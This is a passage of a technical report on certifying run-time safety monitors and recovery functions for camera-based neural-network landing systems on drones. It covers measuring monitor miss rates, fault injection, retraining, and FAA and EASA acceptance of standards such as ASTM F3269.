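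Their controller plans two paths at every step, one that continues the mission and one that reaches a recovery set without using perception. Both start with the same command, so if the network fails at the next step, the recovery path is still available. The controller does not take a step that would leave it without a recovery path.

The test used a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 metres of a runway's centreline. Its neural network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. In one set of 20 runs without the fallback, rain started after 20 seconds and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. The new controller could tolerate errors of up to 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. When a monitor flagged the network's error as exceeding either limit, the aircraft braked to a stop, using only its measured speed.

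The monitor measured how badly an autoencoder reconstructed the camera image. Sinha and colleagues calibrated it on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With the permitted miss rate set at 10 per cent, they saw no aircraft leave its bounds, and over 80 per cent of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

The 1.3 metres corresponds to ε in the taxiing formula, and the monitor must detect when that figure no longer holds. The guarantee therefore depends on an image detector, and it covers only the mix of weather in the calibration runs. To guarantee a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the designer would also need about 1,000 calibration runs in which the network went wrong.

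### Stopping, going around and landing

The further an aircraft gets into a landing, the less a recovery function can do without perception:

| Situation | Recovery | Assured data it needs | Where coverage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Brake to a stop | Speed | Ice, and places where stopping is unsafe |
| Approach | Go around | Attitude, airspeed, height, and position if there are obstacles | Where the drone is too low to climb away |
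| Final metres | Land straight ahead | Direction of travel, height, and a limit on the starting offset | Where drift would carry the drone off the runway |

Stopping works almost everywhere on a taxiway. On ice, the taxiing example has no valid threshold at 8 m/s but has one of 5.4 metres at 4 m/s, so a speed limit restores coverage. Runway crossings are harder because, if an aircraft needs 20 metres to react and stop, the decision to stop must come at least 20 metres before the runway. After that point the aircraft needs a different recovery, such as continuing straight across by compass.

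Sinha and colleagues simulated a similar problem with a delivery drone that could land safely on either side of a busy road but not on it. The drone slowed down, then crossed only once it had a path to the landing zone on the far side. With a comparison controller that looked for a landing place only after the network failed, the drone came down on the road. ASTM notes that coverage can consist of disconnected areas, and this example shows that an aircraft may need to change how it flies to pass safely between them.

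A go-around doesn't need the runway's position. In another of their simulations, a drone lost its camera-based position estimate while landing and climbed away using only its orientation and velocity, provided it started high enough. It climbed into open space, but at a real site with buildings or masts, the recovery function also needs an assured position and a surveyed, obstacle-free path. After the climb, a fixed-wing drone cannot stop and wait, so it needs a safe circle to fly and somewhere it can land without the neural network.

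Coverage for a go-around also depends on the trigger threshold. The cargo drone's go-around works down to 300 metres from touchdown, where the correct height is about 16 metres. But if the monitor acts when the drone is 8 metres too low, the go-around at that distance starts from a height of only 8 metres. If the manoeuvre needs 16 metres of height, the drone must start it at least 450 metres out. Comparing the network's distance estimate directly with satellite navigation would raise the alarm earlier and preserve more of the coverage.

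Below that point, the drone has to land. Suppose it may be up to 12 metres off the centreline when the monitor withdraws the network, and the recovery function can hold its direction of travel to within 1 degree. If the drone is 100 metres from touchdown, it drifts by up to 1.7 metres and lands within 13.7 metres of the centreline, just inside the edge of a 30-metre runway. From 300 metres, it can drift by 5.2 metres and may miss the runway. The 12-metre limit also has to come from an assured source. If the recovery function relies on the network's report that the drone is on the centreline, an error in that report can make the recovery fail too.

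An alarm may do more harm than good if it comes after the last safe go-around but before the first safe straight-ahead landing. Suppose that any recovery attempted in that interval has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a crash, and that ignoring a real network error has a 90 per cent chance. Recovery is then safer only if more than a third of alarms are real. If the network makes a dangerous error on 1 approach in 10,000 and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, about 9 per cent of alarms are real, so continuing is safer for the drone.

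That reasoning may help a designer choose the less dangerous action in an emergency, but it does not close the gap in coverage, since neither action keeps the drone within its bounds. The F-16 system has a similar gap because its requirements forbid automatic recoveries during landing. A conscious pilot lands the F-16, but a drone that lands by camera has no such protection when it depends most on its network.

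### Reducing what the network may do

Torens and colleagues propose an alternative to a separate recovery function. In their traffic-avoidance system, a "scope selector" replaces the usual switch and limits which outputs of the complex function may pass. It can withhold warnings or cautions, or allow only vertical or only horizontal manoeuvres. If another aircraft does not report its altitude, for example, the system can still recommend a turn.

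They limit the idea to modular functions for which reduced performance is better than none and producing no output is safe. The idea also departs from the standard's requirement for at least one recovery function. An applicant could argue that the restricted output serves as the recovery function, but would have to show that the monitor has validated every output it still allows.

A runway detector is much less modular because its estimates of distance, sideways position and heading all come from the same four runway corners. One misplaced corner can change all three, so withdrawing the distance estimate would not make the sideways position trustworthy. Each output that remained in use would need its own independent check.

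Limiting the aircraft's speed is more promising. Under Cofer's SLOW command, the network can keep steering while an assured function limits the speed, which gives the monitor more time to catch a mistake. A fixed-wing drone on approach cannot slow down for long because it needs a minimum airspeed to fly. A drone that can hover could stop its descent and wait for better measurements, although it would still need an assured position to avoid drifting into an obstacle.

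## Producing evidence that the monitor works

An applicant has to show that the monitor's software does what its specification requires (verification) and that a monitor built to that specification catches the network's dangerous errors (validation). Evidence for one does not count towards the other. The drone's original monitor could pass verification but not validation.

### From a requirement to code

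Most monitor rules are short statements about data that arrive over time, and RTLola is a language for writing them. Sensor readings enter as input streams, equations turn them into output streams, and a trigger raises an alarm when a condition becomes true. On the drone, the comparison between the network's distance and satellite navigation might look like this:

```
input network_distance_m : Float64
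input surveyed_distance_m : Float64
/// Requirement 12
output difference := abs(network_distance_m - surveyed_distance_m)
trigger difference > 100.0 "Distance mismatch"
```

Before generating code, the RTLola tools check that no stream depends on its own current value, work out how much memory each stream needs, and set the order of the calculations.

Torens and colleagues compile RTLola into Rust code. To fit DO-178C, they treat an English sentence as the high-level requirement, the RTLola lines as the low-level requirement, and the Rust as the source code. An engineer writes the requirement's number in an RTLola comment, and the compiler copies it into every block of Rust it generates for that requirement. A reviewer can therefore trace each requirement from the English sentence to the code.

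They claim no special credit for generating the code automatically, so people still review and test the Rust as if an engineer had typed it. The alternative, which they leave for later work, is to qualify the compiler itself under DO-330, RTCA's guidance on software tools. That would be a substantial project. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a different verification tool, DO-330 calls for documented requirements for the tool, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling its faults and strict version control. Each release that changes what the tool can do may need qualifying again.

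The printed examples in Torens and colleagues inadvertently show why human review matters here. For six of the 16 DO-178C objectives in their compliance table, the only reason given is that automated compilation ensures compliance. But one generated function should calculate a bearing error as arctan(370.4 ÷ (range − 370.4)), and the Rust in the paper calculates 370.4 ÷ range − arctan(370.4). At a range of 10 nautical miles, the printed code gives −1.55 radians instead of 0.020. This could easily be a slip in preparing the figure, but an applicant who had relied on the compiler alone could not tell whether it was.

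The RTLola specification in the same example has two more problems, which even a perfect compiler would reproduce. The rule requires the bearing error to stay below a limit, but the trigger fires when the error is below it. The formula also gives the error in radians, while the limits are in degrees. If an engineer corrected only the trigger, the monitor would compare 0.020 (radians) with a limit of 1.5 (degrees) and never raise an alarm.

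### A proof for each compiled monitor

Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, address mistakes in the generated code. Their tool works with Copilot, a NASA language similar to RTLola that compiles to C. Each time a monitor is compiled, the tool tries to prove that the resulting C program matches its specification, rather than trying to prove the compiler correct for every possible monitor.

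The proof is a bisimulation, which pairs each state of one system with a state of the other and shows that the pairs stay together. One of their examples is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. In Copilot the temperatures form an endless stream. In C they sit in an array of five, and each new reading overwrites the oldest. The tool proves three things:

1. At the start, the array holds the same five temperatures as the stream.
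2. If the array and the stream match at any step, they still match after the next one, whatever reading arrives.
3. At every step, both versions raise the same alarms with the same values.

The two therefore behave identically for any sequence of readings, however long. For the thermostat, an automated solver completes 5 small proofs for the starting state and 44 for the steps and alarms. The tool can also prove that the C code never reads outside its arrays or overflows an integer.

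It found bugs in Copilot, including memory errors and a function that returned 1 instead of 0 for the sign of zero. It also checked monitors that NASA's Langley Research Center has flown. These monitors warn when a drone is about to make a dangerous mode change, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite signal.

The proof has several gaps that an applicant would need to fill with other evidence:

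- **The specification:** the tool would happily prove that C code matches a trigger pointing the wrong way.
- **The C compiler:** the proof covers code compiled with optimisation switched off. If the flight version uses optimisation, the applicant is trusting the compiler to preserve its behaviour.
- **Decimal arithmetic:** by default, the tool checks that both versions apply the same floating-point operations in the same order. It does not check that the rounded result is accurate enough.
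- **The response to an alarm:** the tool assumes that the code which acts on an alarm, such as the command to go around, never corrupts the monitor's memory.
- **Time:** the Langley team used separate tests to show that the monitors ran within limits on time and memory.

Scott and colleagues are also still working out how to present these proofs so that auditors will accept them.

RTLola does not seem to have an equivalent yet. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020) describes a compiler whose output an automated verifier can check, but the compiler is for Lola, the simpler language that RTLola extends with real-time features. An applicant who uses RTLola today should plan to review and test the generated code.

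### Testing in stages

*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the German aircraft maker Volocopter tested RTLola monitors in four stages. Engineers first ran a monitor on recorded flight logs, then with a simulated aircraft, then on the real flight hardware with simulated or replayed data, and finally in flight. As *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) points out, engineers can validate a specification on logs long before installing the monitor in an aircraft. For example, a reversed trigger would probably show up on the first log.

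Baumeister and colleagues insist that the specification must not change after the log stage, because a change would invalidate the earlier results. An adapter changes instead, to convert each environment's data into the monitor's input format. The adapter checks at start-up that every input has a source, but this check would not detect a height supplied in feet instead of metres. The applicant therefore has to verify the flight version of the adapter separately, whatever the results of the log stage.

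Some monitors reached test flights on a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kg. They reported to the ground station and did not trigger recoveries, so the flights provide little evidence of whether a monitor and a recovery function work together in time.

### Measuring the miss rate

The miss rate is the fraction of the network's dangerous errors that the monitor fails to catch, so flights without a dangerous error don't help to estimate it. Suppose that the drone's network makes one dangerous error per 10,000 landings. An applicant with records of 100,000 landings would then have only about 10 dangerous errors to test the monitor on. Even if the monitor caught all 10, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The same records give an excellent estimate of the false alarm rate, and an applicant may be tempted to present them as good evidence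 for both rates.

Someone must also decide which errors are dangerous. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) argue in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that this assumption usually goes unstated. They score a monitor by the hazard it removes, the hazard that remains and the mission performance lost, and they weight each error by its consequences. For a car, overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement is less dangerous than overlooking one on the road. For the drone, a reasonable definition of a dangerous error is one that would take it outside its predefined bounds if nothing intervened. The applicant should fix the definition before testing, because counting harmless errors that the monitor catches easily would make the miss rate look better than it is.

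The number of failures needed follows from a short calculation. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n independent failures in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest m that is still plausible after n failures without a miss:

m ≈ 3 ÷ n

To claim a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the applicant needs to test the monitor on about 3,000 failures with no misses. With one miss, the number of failures needed rises to about 4,700, and with two, to about 6,300.

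At one failure per 10,000 landings, collecting 3,000 failures would take 30 million landings, or 41 years for a fleet of 100 drones each landing 20 times a day. The network would have to stay unchanged throughout, and the operator would need an independent record of the drone's position on every landing, because an error the monitor misses raises no alarm.

The monitor was meant to reduce undetected errors to 1 in 10 million landings. Testing that figure directly, without measuring the monitor separately, would also take about 30 million landings. Splitting the claim into a network error rate and a miss rate therefore greatly reduces the testing needed, but only if the applicant can produce failures faster than they occur in ordinary flights.

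The failures also have to be independent, and failures on images of the same approach or runway are not. The runway study in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* had about 447 wrong answers in its main test, spread over at most 79 runways. If a monitor had caught them all, the formula would give an upper limit of 0.7 per cent when counting images, but at least about 4 per cent when counting runways.

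### Simulation and injected faults

Simulators can supply failures at a practical rate. If an approach takes two minutes, 30 million of them take a million hours, or about six weeks on 1,000 simulators running at normal speed. Testers can reduce the number of approaches by concentrating on conditions where the network fails. If 1 approach in 500 is hazy and haze causes every dangerous error, the 30 million approaches would include 60,000 hazy ones. Simulating only those would still produce 3,000 failures, because the network fails on 1 hazy approach in 20. The monitor's measured miss rate would then apply only to errors that haze causes.

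Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, count a monitor's misses by replaying simulated crashes. They let a neural network drive a simulated car until it crashes, recording every action, and then replay the same run with a lidar-based monitor that may brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Without the replay, an early false alarm might slow the car so that the crash never happened, and the monitor would seem to have prevented it. Coverage is the share of crashes the monitor prevents, so the miss rate is one minus the coverage.

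The drone's applicant could replay recorded approaches in the same way. But the method leaves out accidents caused by false alarms, which need a separate test for the last 300 metres before touchdown. The simulator must also give the monitor realistic satellite positioning errors. An applicant can easily feed the monitor the simulator's exact position by mistake, and almost any monitor would do well with that.

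Testers can also create failures deliberately, which is called fault injection. What the result is worth depends on where they put the fault:

| Where the fault goes in | What the test shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network's output, such as adding 300 metres | Whether the monitor's arithmetic, the switch and the recovery work in time | Whether the real cause would also mislead the monitor |
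| Camera image, such as added fog | How the network and any image-based monitor react | Whether real fog affects the image in the same way |
| Simulated scene | How all the sensors and software respond together | Causes that the simulator does not model |

Changing the network's output is the cheapest option and is useful for checking the designer's calculations. Testers can increase the error a metre at a time until the monitor raises an alarm, then compare that error with the calculated threshold. They can also try sudden jumps, slow drifts and intermittent faults.

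Fault-injection tests can badly mislead when the monitor shares a sensor with the network. If testers simulate the effect of haze by adding 300 metres to the network's output on a clear day, an image-based monitor still receives a clear image, which it would not in real haze. Testers have to inject the fault early enough to affect everything the real cause would affect. They can find that point from the list of shared dependencies produced by the earlier tracing.

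Faults added to the image tend to be cruder than real ones, which is a different weakness. In the runway study, the image-statistics monitor caught every error when the researchers added even the mildest level of random noise, but it did so by rejecting almost every noisy image. The same monitor misses four out of five errors on unaltered images, so an applicant who had tested only with noise would have reported a miss rate of zero without discovering this.

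Testers can also inject only the faults they have thought of, and these are often the same faults the monitor's designer had in mind. Having a separate team choose the faults helps somewhat.

Real failures are the best check on all this, even when there are few. Suppose simulation gives a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and test flights have produced 20 real failures that nobody used in designing the monitor. If the monitor catches all 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, so the result does little to confirm the simulated rate. But a single miss would be a good reason to distrust that rate, because if it were right, the chance of any misses among the 20 would be only about 2 per cent.

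### Retraining the network after approval

ASTM lists among the benefits of RTA that designers should be able to upgrade the complex function after approval with minimal changes to the certification. This may be the most valuable benefit for a company whose network improves with each batch of flight data. However, it appears in the standard's section on significance and use, and no numbered requirement specifies which evidence remains valid after an upgrade.

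The promise holds best when the monitor is separate from the network and its safety argument covers every error above a certain size. The drone's satellite-based corridor check detects any error of more than about 150 metres in the runway's distance, whatever caused it. Retraining the network does not change the geometry, the satellite receiver or the go-around, so the applicant can keep the evidence for all three. The applicant needs to confirm only that the new network still works with the same interfaces and does not trigger recoveries too often.

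If the case rests on a measured miss rate, separating the monitor from the network is not enough. Terrosi and colleagues tested their monitor with the driving network at successive stages of the network's training. Although the monitor used a lidar and the network used other sensors, they found that improving the network could make the monitor less effective, and that a round of training could make the network safer on its own but the car as a whole less safe.

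This sounds paradoxical, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that the drone's monitor catches every sudden jump in the runway position and misses every steady error. These invented figures are per 100,000 landings:

| | Sudden jumps | Steady errors | Miss rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 9 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Retrained network | 1 | 2 | 67% | 2 |

The retrained network makes 3 dangerous errors instead of 10, but the monitor misses 2 of them, up from 1. An applicant who multiplied the new number of errors by the monitor's old miss rate of 1 in 10 would claim 0.3 undetected errors, when the true figure is 2.

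Ordinary engineering practice could push a network in this direction. If developers choose new training images from flights on which the monitor raised an alarm, they teach the network to avoid the errors that the monitor already catches, while the errors it misses never enter the training set. Developers can reduce this bias by checking a sample of all flights, including those without alarms, against an independent record of the aircraft's position.

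Monitors that read something from the network need more work after an update. Guerin and colleagues stress that a monitor's measured performance is valid only for one particular network and one set of operating conditions. How much evidence the applicant has to renew depends on what the monitor reads:

| What the monitor reads | What retraining can change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measurements only | The mix of errors and the number of recoveries | Any measured miss rate, and the false alarm rate |
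| Network's answer, to compare with an independent measurement | The network's ordinary error, on which the alarm limit depends | The alarm limit, the false alarm rate and any measured miss rate |
| Network's estimate of its own error | How well that estimate matches the real error | Calibration, miss rate and false alarm rate |
| Values inside the network | The meaning of every value | The monitor's learned limits and all the tests that used them |

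The earlier limit of 100 metres for the comparison with satellite navigation allowed for an ordinary network error of 60 metres. If a new version of the network is better in haze but has an ordinary error of 90 metres in clear weather, the combined error rises from about 61 to 91 metres, and false alarms will become much more common. Retraining causes the most trouble for a monitor that reads the network's internal values, because a value that used to respond to runway edges may respond to something else, and the old limits may then be meaningless.

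Improving the network also makes the evidence harder to collect. If the new network fails a fifth as often, testers need five times as many simulated approaches to find another 3,000 failures. Replaying the old failures is still a worthwhile quick check, but the new network may handle most of those cases correctly and fail in different ways.

### Findings that should cost the applicant credit

A reviewer should refuse credit for the monitor's ability to catch network errors if:

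- the applicant measured the miss rate on ordinary flights, with few or no dangerous errors among them;
- the monitor received the simulator's true position during tests but depends on the network's estimate in flight;
- developers have retrained the network, and nobody has retested a monitor that reads its error estimates or internal values;
- the monitor's specification changed after the tests that are supposed to support it.

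A reviewer should reduce the credit if:

- testers injected every fault at the network's output, which supports claims about arithmetic and timing only;
- the applicant counted images as separate failures when many came from the same approach or runway;
- all the failures had one cause, such as haze, in which case the credit should cover that cause alone;
- the measured miss rate of a separate monitor comes from an earlier version of the network;
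- the proof of the monitor's code covers an unoptimised version and the aircraft flies an optimised one, without further tests of the code on board.

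## Presenting the case to an aviation authority

A company can meet every requirement in F3269 and still earn no credit, because ASTM has no power to approve aircraft. F3269 is a consensus standard, written by volunteers from industry, research and government. Meeting it earns credit only when an aviation authority accepts the standard, either for a whole rule or for one applicant's project.

On 18 November 2026, the FAA accepted a different ASTM standard for a whole rule. Manufacturers may now use one edition, F3264-25, to show that a design meets 65 sections of Part 23, the US rules for small aeroplanes (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*). However, the FAA declined to accept some provisions on loss of control for every applicant, and it limited which aeroplanes may use the simplified structural calculations. Manufacturers can still propose other methods.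 The FAA also accepted an ASTM standard for drones that broadcast their identity, but only with additions of its own (FAA, 2022, *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft*).

The FAA does not appear to have published such a notice for F3269. Mike Vukas of the FAA co-wrote the account of the revision with Nagarajan and colleagues, but an employee's work on a standard does not commit the agency to accepting it. ASTM acknowledges in the 2021 edition that no accepted formal guidance then existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

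One added sentence could also fix the largest gap in F3269 for perception, by forbidding the monitor from relying on any value that the network can corrupt. An applicant can propose that sentence for a single project without waiting for the FAA to write it.

### What compliance with F3269 consists of

ASTM's requirements take effect as entries in the larger system's specification, which the designer then verifies and validates. For the cargo drone with a satellite-based monitor, part of the result might look like this:

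| ASTM requirement | Entry in the drone's specification | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM-003, consistency checking | Reject the network's distance if it differs from the satellite-based distance by more than 100 m | Feed in differences of 99 and 101 m | Show that dangerous errors exceed the limit and ordinary ones rarely do |
| RTAS-006, use only within coverage | Stop using the network 500 m from touchdown | Test the cut-off on simulated approaches | Show that a go-around from there clears the ground |
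| SM-005, recovery at the threshold | Start the go-around when the drone is 8 m below the glide path | Measure the delay on the flight computer | Show that the drone never sinks more than 15 m low |
| None | Calculate the drone's position without any value derived from the network | Trace the monitor's inputs | Show that the position stays correct when haze misleads the network |

The last entry has no counterpart in the standard, but the case depends on it most. A table like this is far more useful than a statement that the drone complies with F3269, because an authority can accept or reject each line separately.

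ASTM asks only for "acceptable engineering practices" in verification and validation, so the applicant and the authority have to agree on which practices are acceptable. The standard also does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so the applicant needs a separate plan for it.

### The FAA's three questions about run-time assurance

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, starts from the existing rules, which require equipment to perform its intended function and the designer to reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for networks that stop learning before they enter service, but considers the current software and hardware guidance inadequate.

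Run-time assurance appears in the roadmap as a research topic. The FAA writes that continuous monitoring of an output against a preset limit "may be extendable" to learned systems, and it does not mention F3269. It wants answers to three questions, which an applicant could use as the outline for a first meeting:

1. **Did the designers build the evaluation model correctly?** For the drone, this covers how the monitor judges the network. The applicant can answer with the traced inputs, the calculated threshold and the measured miss rate.
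2. **If the secondary system can guarantee safe performance, why is it only the backup?** A go-around keeps the drone safe but doesn't deliver the cargo. An applicant whose backup is a second landing system has a harder question to answer.
3. **How confident can anyone be in that guarantee?** The applicant can offer level A evidence for the go-around, limited to the distances at which it works.

The first question is the hardest to answer for a perception network, and it has no good answer if the monitor takes the runway position from that network.

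Two other passages in the roadmap affect the drone. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate on small uncrewed aircraft even for systems that could lead to loss of control. The network on such an aircraft could start at level D, with no need for a monitor to lower its level. But a drone that carries cargo down a three-degree glide path to a full-length runway may not count as small.

The roadmap also requires safety assurance for every new version of a trained network. This makes upgrades after approval less easy than ASTM promises, although the FAA wants the effort to be proportionate to the revision. An applicant who plans to retrain should agree with the authority at the outset which evidence to renew for each update.

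The FAA estimated in 2024 that harmonised methods for high-criticality learned systems might be possible in three to five years, so 2027 at the earliest. It planned to draft two AI policy documents by the end of 2024 and issue position papers on particular uses in early 2026, but it gave no date for advisory circulars, its usual form of public guidance. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. Final policies appear in a separate FAA database, which an applicant should check before the first meeting. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such applications with confidence, though the work behind it ended in 2024.

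### What the FAA has agreed to for a neural network

Until general guidance exists, the FAA settles new questions through issue papers, which record a problem on one project and the agreed way to show compliance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, September 2025) describes an approved issue paper for a Collins Aerospace project. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins.

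The Collins function recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose the function because it is level D and the pilot makes the decision. The company first sent the FAA a white paper covering three subjects:

- the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate;
- the training data, how Collins collected them, and the training procedure and tools;
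- test results showing that the network met its requirements.

The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and the issue paper applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The agreement covers a way of showing compliance for a level D advisory network. It gives no credit for a run-time monitor, and the network's function is not perception. An algorithm already exists for the task, so developers can presumably calculate the right answer for any input, which nobody can do for a runway image. The drone's applicant can copy the white paper's contents but would have to add the monitor's inputs, coverage and recovery.

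### The drone rule and its ASTM standards

Part 108 is the FAA's planned rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025 and had to issue the final rule by 7 December 2026. As of 3 December, the final text had been under White House review since July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that manufacturers would show compliance with the proposed Part 108 mainly through FAA-approved consensus standards, then obtain an "airworthiness acceptance" instead of traditional certification. ASTM standards would therefore matter more under Part 108 than in an ordinary project, but each would still need the FAA's approval.

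Autonomy Global's *Developing ASTM Standards to Support FAA's Future Part 108 Rules* reports that ASTM has planned its standards around the rule's expected themes, including airworthiness and detect-and-avoid. Two revisions began in 2025:

- ASTM's *Revision of F3478-20 Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability* (2025) updates a flight demonstration programme for low-risk drones. It is meant to complement a "meta-standard" that ASTM is developing for Part 108.
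- ASTM's *Revision of F3201-24 Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software* (2025) adapts a drone software standard to flights beyond line of sight.

Neither notice mentions F3269. The meta-standard might still refer to it, so a drone maker should look there first once the rule is final.

A flight demonstration cannot replace the run-time assurance argument. If the perception system makes one dangerous error per 10,000 landings, a programme of 1,000 landings would probably include none for the monitor to catch.

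Part 108 could also change which perception functions need credit. The proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances, but not near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. A camera-based traffic detector would matter most in those areas, because drones there would have to avoid aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

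### EASA and learning assurance

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA as starting from individual applications and EASA as writing standards first. EASA's main guidance so far is a concept paper, which it updates in stages. Its rulemaking builds on the second issue, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. This issue is not definitive guidance, but EASA can apply it to a project through a Certification Review Item, which serves much the same purpose as an FAA issue paper. EASA has since released a newer version of the concept paper that also covers more automated systems.

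Its central idea is learning assurance. The applicant takes planned, systematic steps to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained network must also meet its requirements, perform well on new data and withstand small disturbances. Cima and colleagues describe the work as a W-shaped process, because it adds a second "V" for data and training to the usual V-shaped sequence of design and verification. After setting the requirements, the drone's developers would:

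1. collect and label images that represent every condition in the requirements;
2. choose the accuracy measures and the network designs to compare;
3. train the networks and select the best one;
4. test it on images kept apart from training, and pass its failures to the safety assessment;
5. convert it to run on the flight computer;
6. check that the converted version is still accurate enough and runs within its time and memory limits;
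7. have the data and their use checked independently.

This process addresses the haze problem earlier than RTA does. If the requirements include haze but the images do not, step 7 should expose the gap before the drone flies. If the requirements omit haze, the team can complete all seven steps without noticing the problem.

EASA treats run-time monitoring as an addition to this work. The concept paper covers safety risk mitigation separately from AI assurance and human factors. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects extra safety measures where engineers cannot fully understand a network's internal logic, and it is exploring run-time monitors, among other methods, as acceptable means of compliance. ASTM, by contrast, presents RTA as either an alternative to design-time assurance or a complement to it. An applicant who uses RTA in place of design-time assurance will have difficulty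 in Europe.

### Whether a monitor can lower the level in Europe

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications whose machine-learning parts include no level A or B items and whose networks learned from labelled examples before entering service. They add that EASA allows no credit or reduction in level simply because a network is part of a larger system, so the network must meet the full requirements of its assigned level.

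This can mean two things for the drone, whose landing function is level A. On a strict interpretation, the network is also level A and EASA would not yet consider it. On a milder one, an independent monitor justifies assigning level C to the network under ARP4754A, and the applicant then meets every learning-assurance objective for level C. The word "simply" supports the milder interpretation, because an independent monitor is a better reason for a lower level than the network merely being part of a larger system. Cima and colleagues' view that RTA cannot reduce the level of a network and its out-of-distribution detector supports the strict one.

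Whether the project can go ahead depends on the answer, so the applicant should ask EASA for it in the first Certification Review Item, before paying for training data. If the drone needs the network all the way to touchdown, both interpretations lead to level A and the project has to wait.

### What followed EASA's 2025 proposal

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal provides a general framework for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them.

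Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to respond to them, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations it intends to amend, including those on initial airworthiness and on drones, so the rules that matter most to the drone's applicant are still to come.

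The first proposal may not fit the drone anyway, because a drone that lands itself with only a remote supervisor probably belongs to EASA's Level 3 (advanced automation). EASA extended its concept paper to Level 3 in June 2026, and Ryan quotes the agency as expecting operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

The industry standard that should supply the detailed methods was also unfinished when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented it to the FAA's technical exchange meeting that August. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, calls it ED-324. SAE members were then voting on Draft 7, and EUROCAE was holding a public consultation on it. The standard covers learning assurance for aircraft and air traffic systems, and fills the gap between ARP4754, which applies at system level, and the existing software and hardware standards.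 An applicant should cite the exact draft or edition used. Publication alone would not mean that the FAA or EASA had accepted the standard.

### How an RTA argument looks on paper

The most detailed published argument comes from military aviation. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Bridging the Gap* how a neural network that controls a vehicle could satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's handbook of airworthiness criteria. An RTA filter checks each of the network's commands and, if one is unsafe, makes the smallest change needed to make it safe.

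The handbook assumes reasoning of this form:

verified controller + verified vehicle → safe vehicle

With RTA, this becomes:

simpler controller properties + verified RTA + simpler vehicle properties → safe vehicle

The researchers examined sections 14 and 15 of the handbook and found two criteria that the usual methods could not practicably satisfy for a complex network. Criterion 14.3.3 requires evaluating software to eliminate hazardous events, and 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function. For these criteria, they wrote an assurance argument, which breaks a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

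The main claim is that the combined system stays safe even when the network gives an unsafe command. The core argument is by mathematical induction. If the vehicle is inside a mathematically defined safe region, the filter can always find a command that keeps it there at the next step. The complete argument requires 51 pieces of evidence, including proofs, simulations, expert reviews and timing analyses. One is the authority's signature on the safety limits, which an applicant should obtain early because everything else depends on those limits.

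Rowanhill and colleagues claim only partial satisfaction of 14.3.3, because the filter prevents only the hazards its limits describe. They did not have time to analyse other relevant sections. No airworthiness authority has approved a vehicle on the basis of the paper.

A perception network would break the induction at its first step, because the filter has to know where the vehicle is now. In haze, the drone is 2,300 metres from touchdown and the filter would start from 2,000. Every later step would follow correctly from a false position. The drone's argument therefore needs another term:

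simpler network properties + verified RTA + simpler vehicle properties + independent position → safe drone

The published list of evidence requires only documentation of the "known control states". For the drone, this item would become the largest part of the argument, covering the traced inputs, the assurance of the satellite receiver and the survey of the runway.

Civil applicants may be able to use the same format. The FAA and NASA are studying an approach based on three "overarching properties". Intent means the specified behaviour is what people want, correctness means the system does what its specification requires, and innocuity means anything else the system does causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. An RTA argument addresses innocuity directly, but only for errors the monitor can detect.

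### Approvals that involve neural perception

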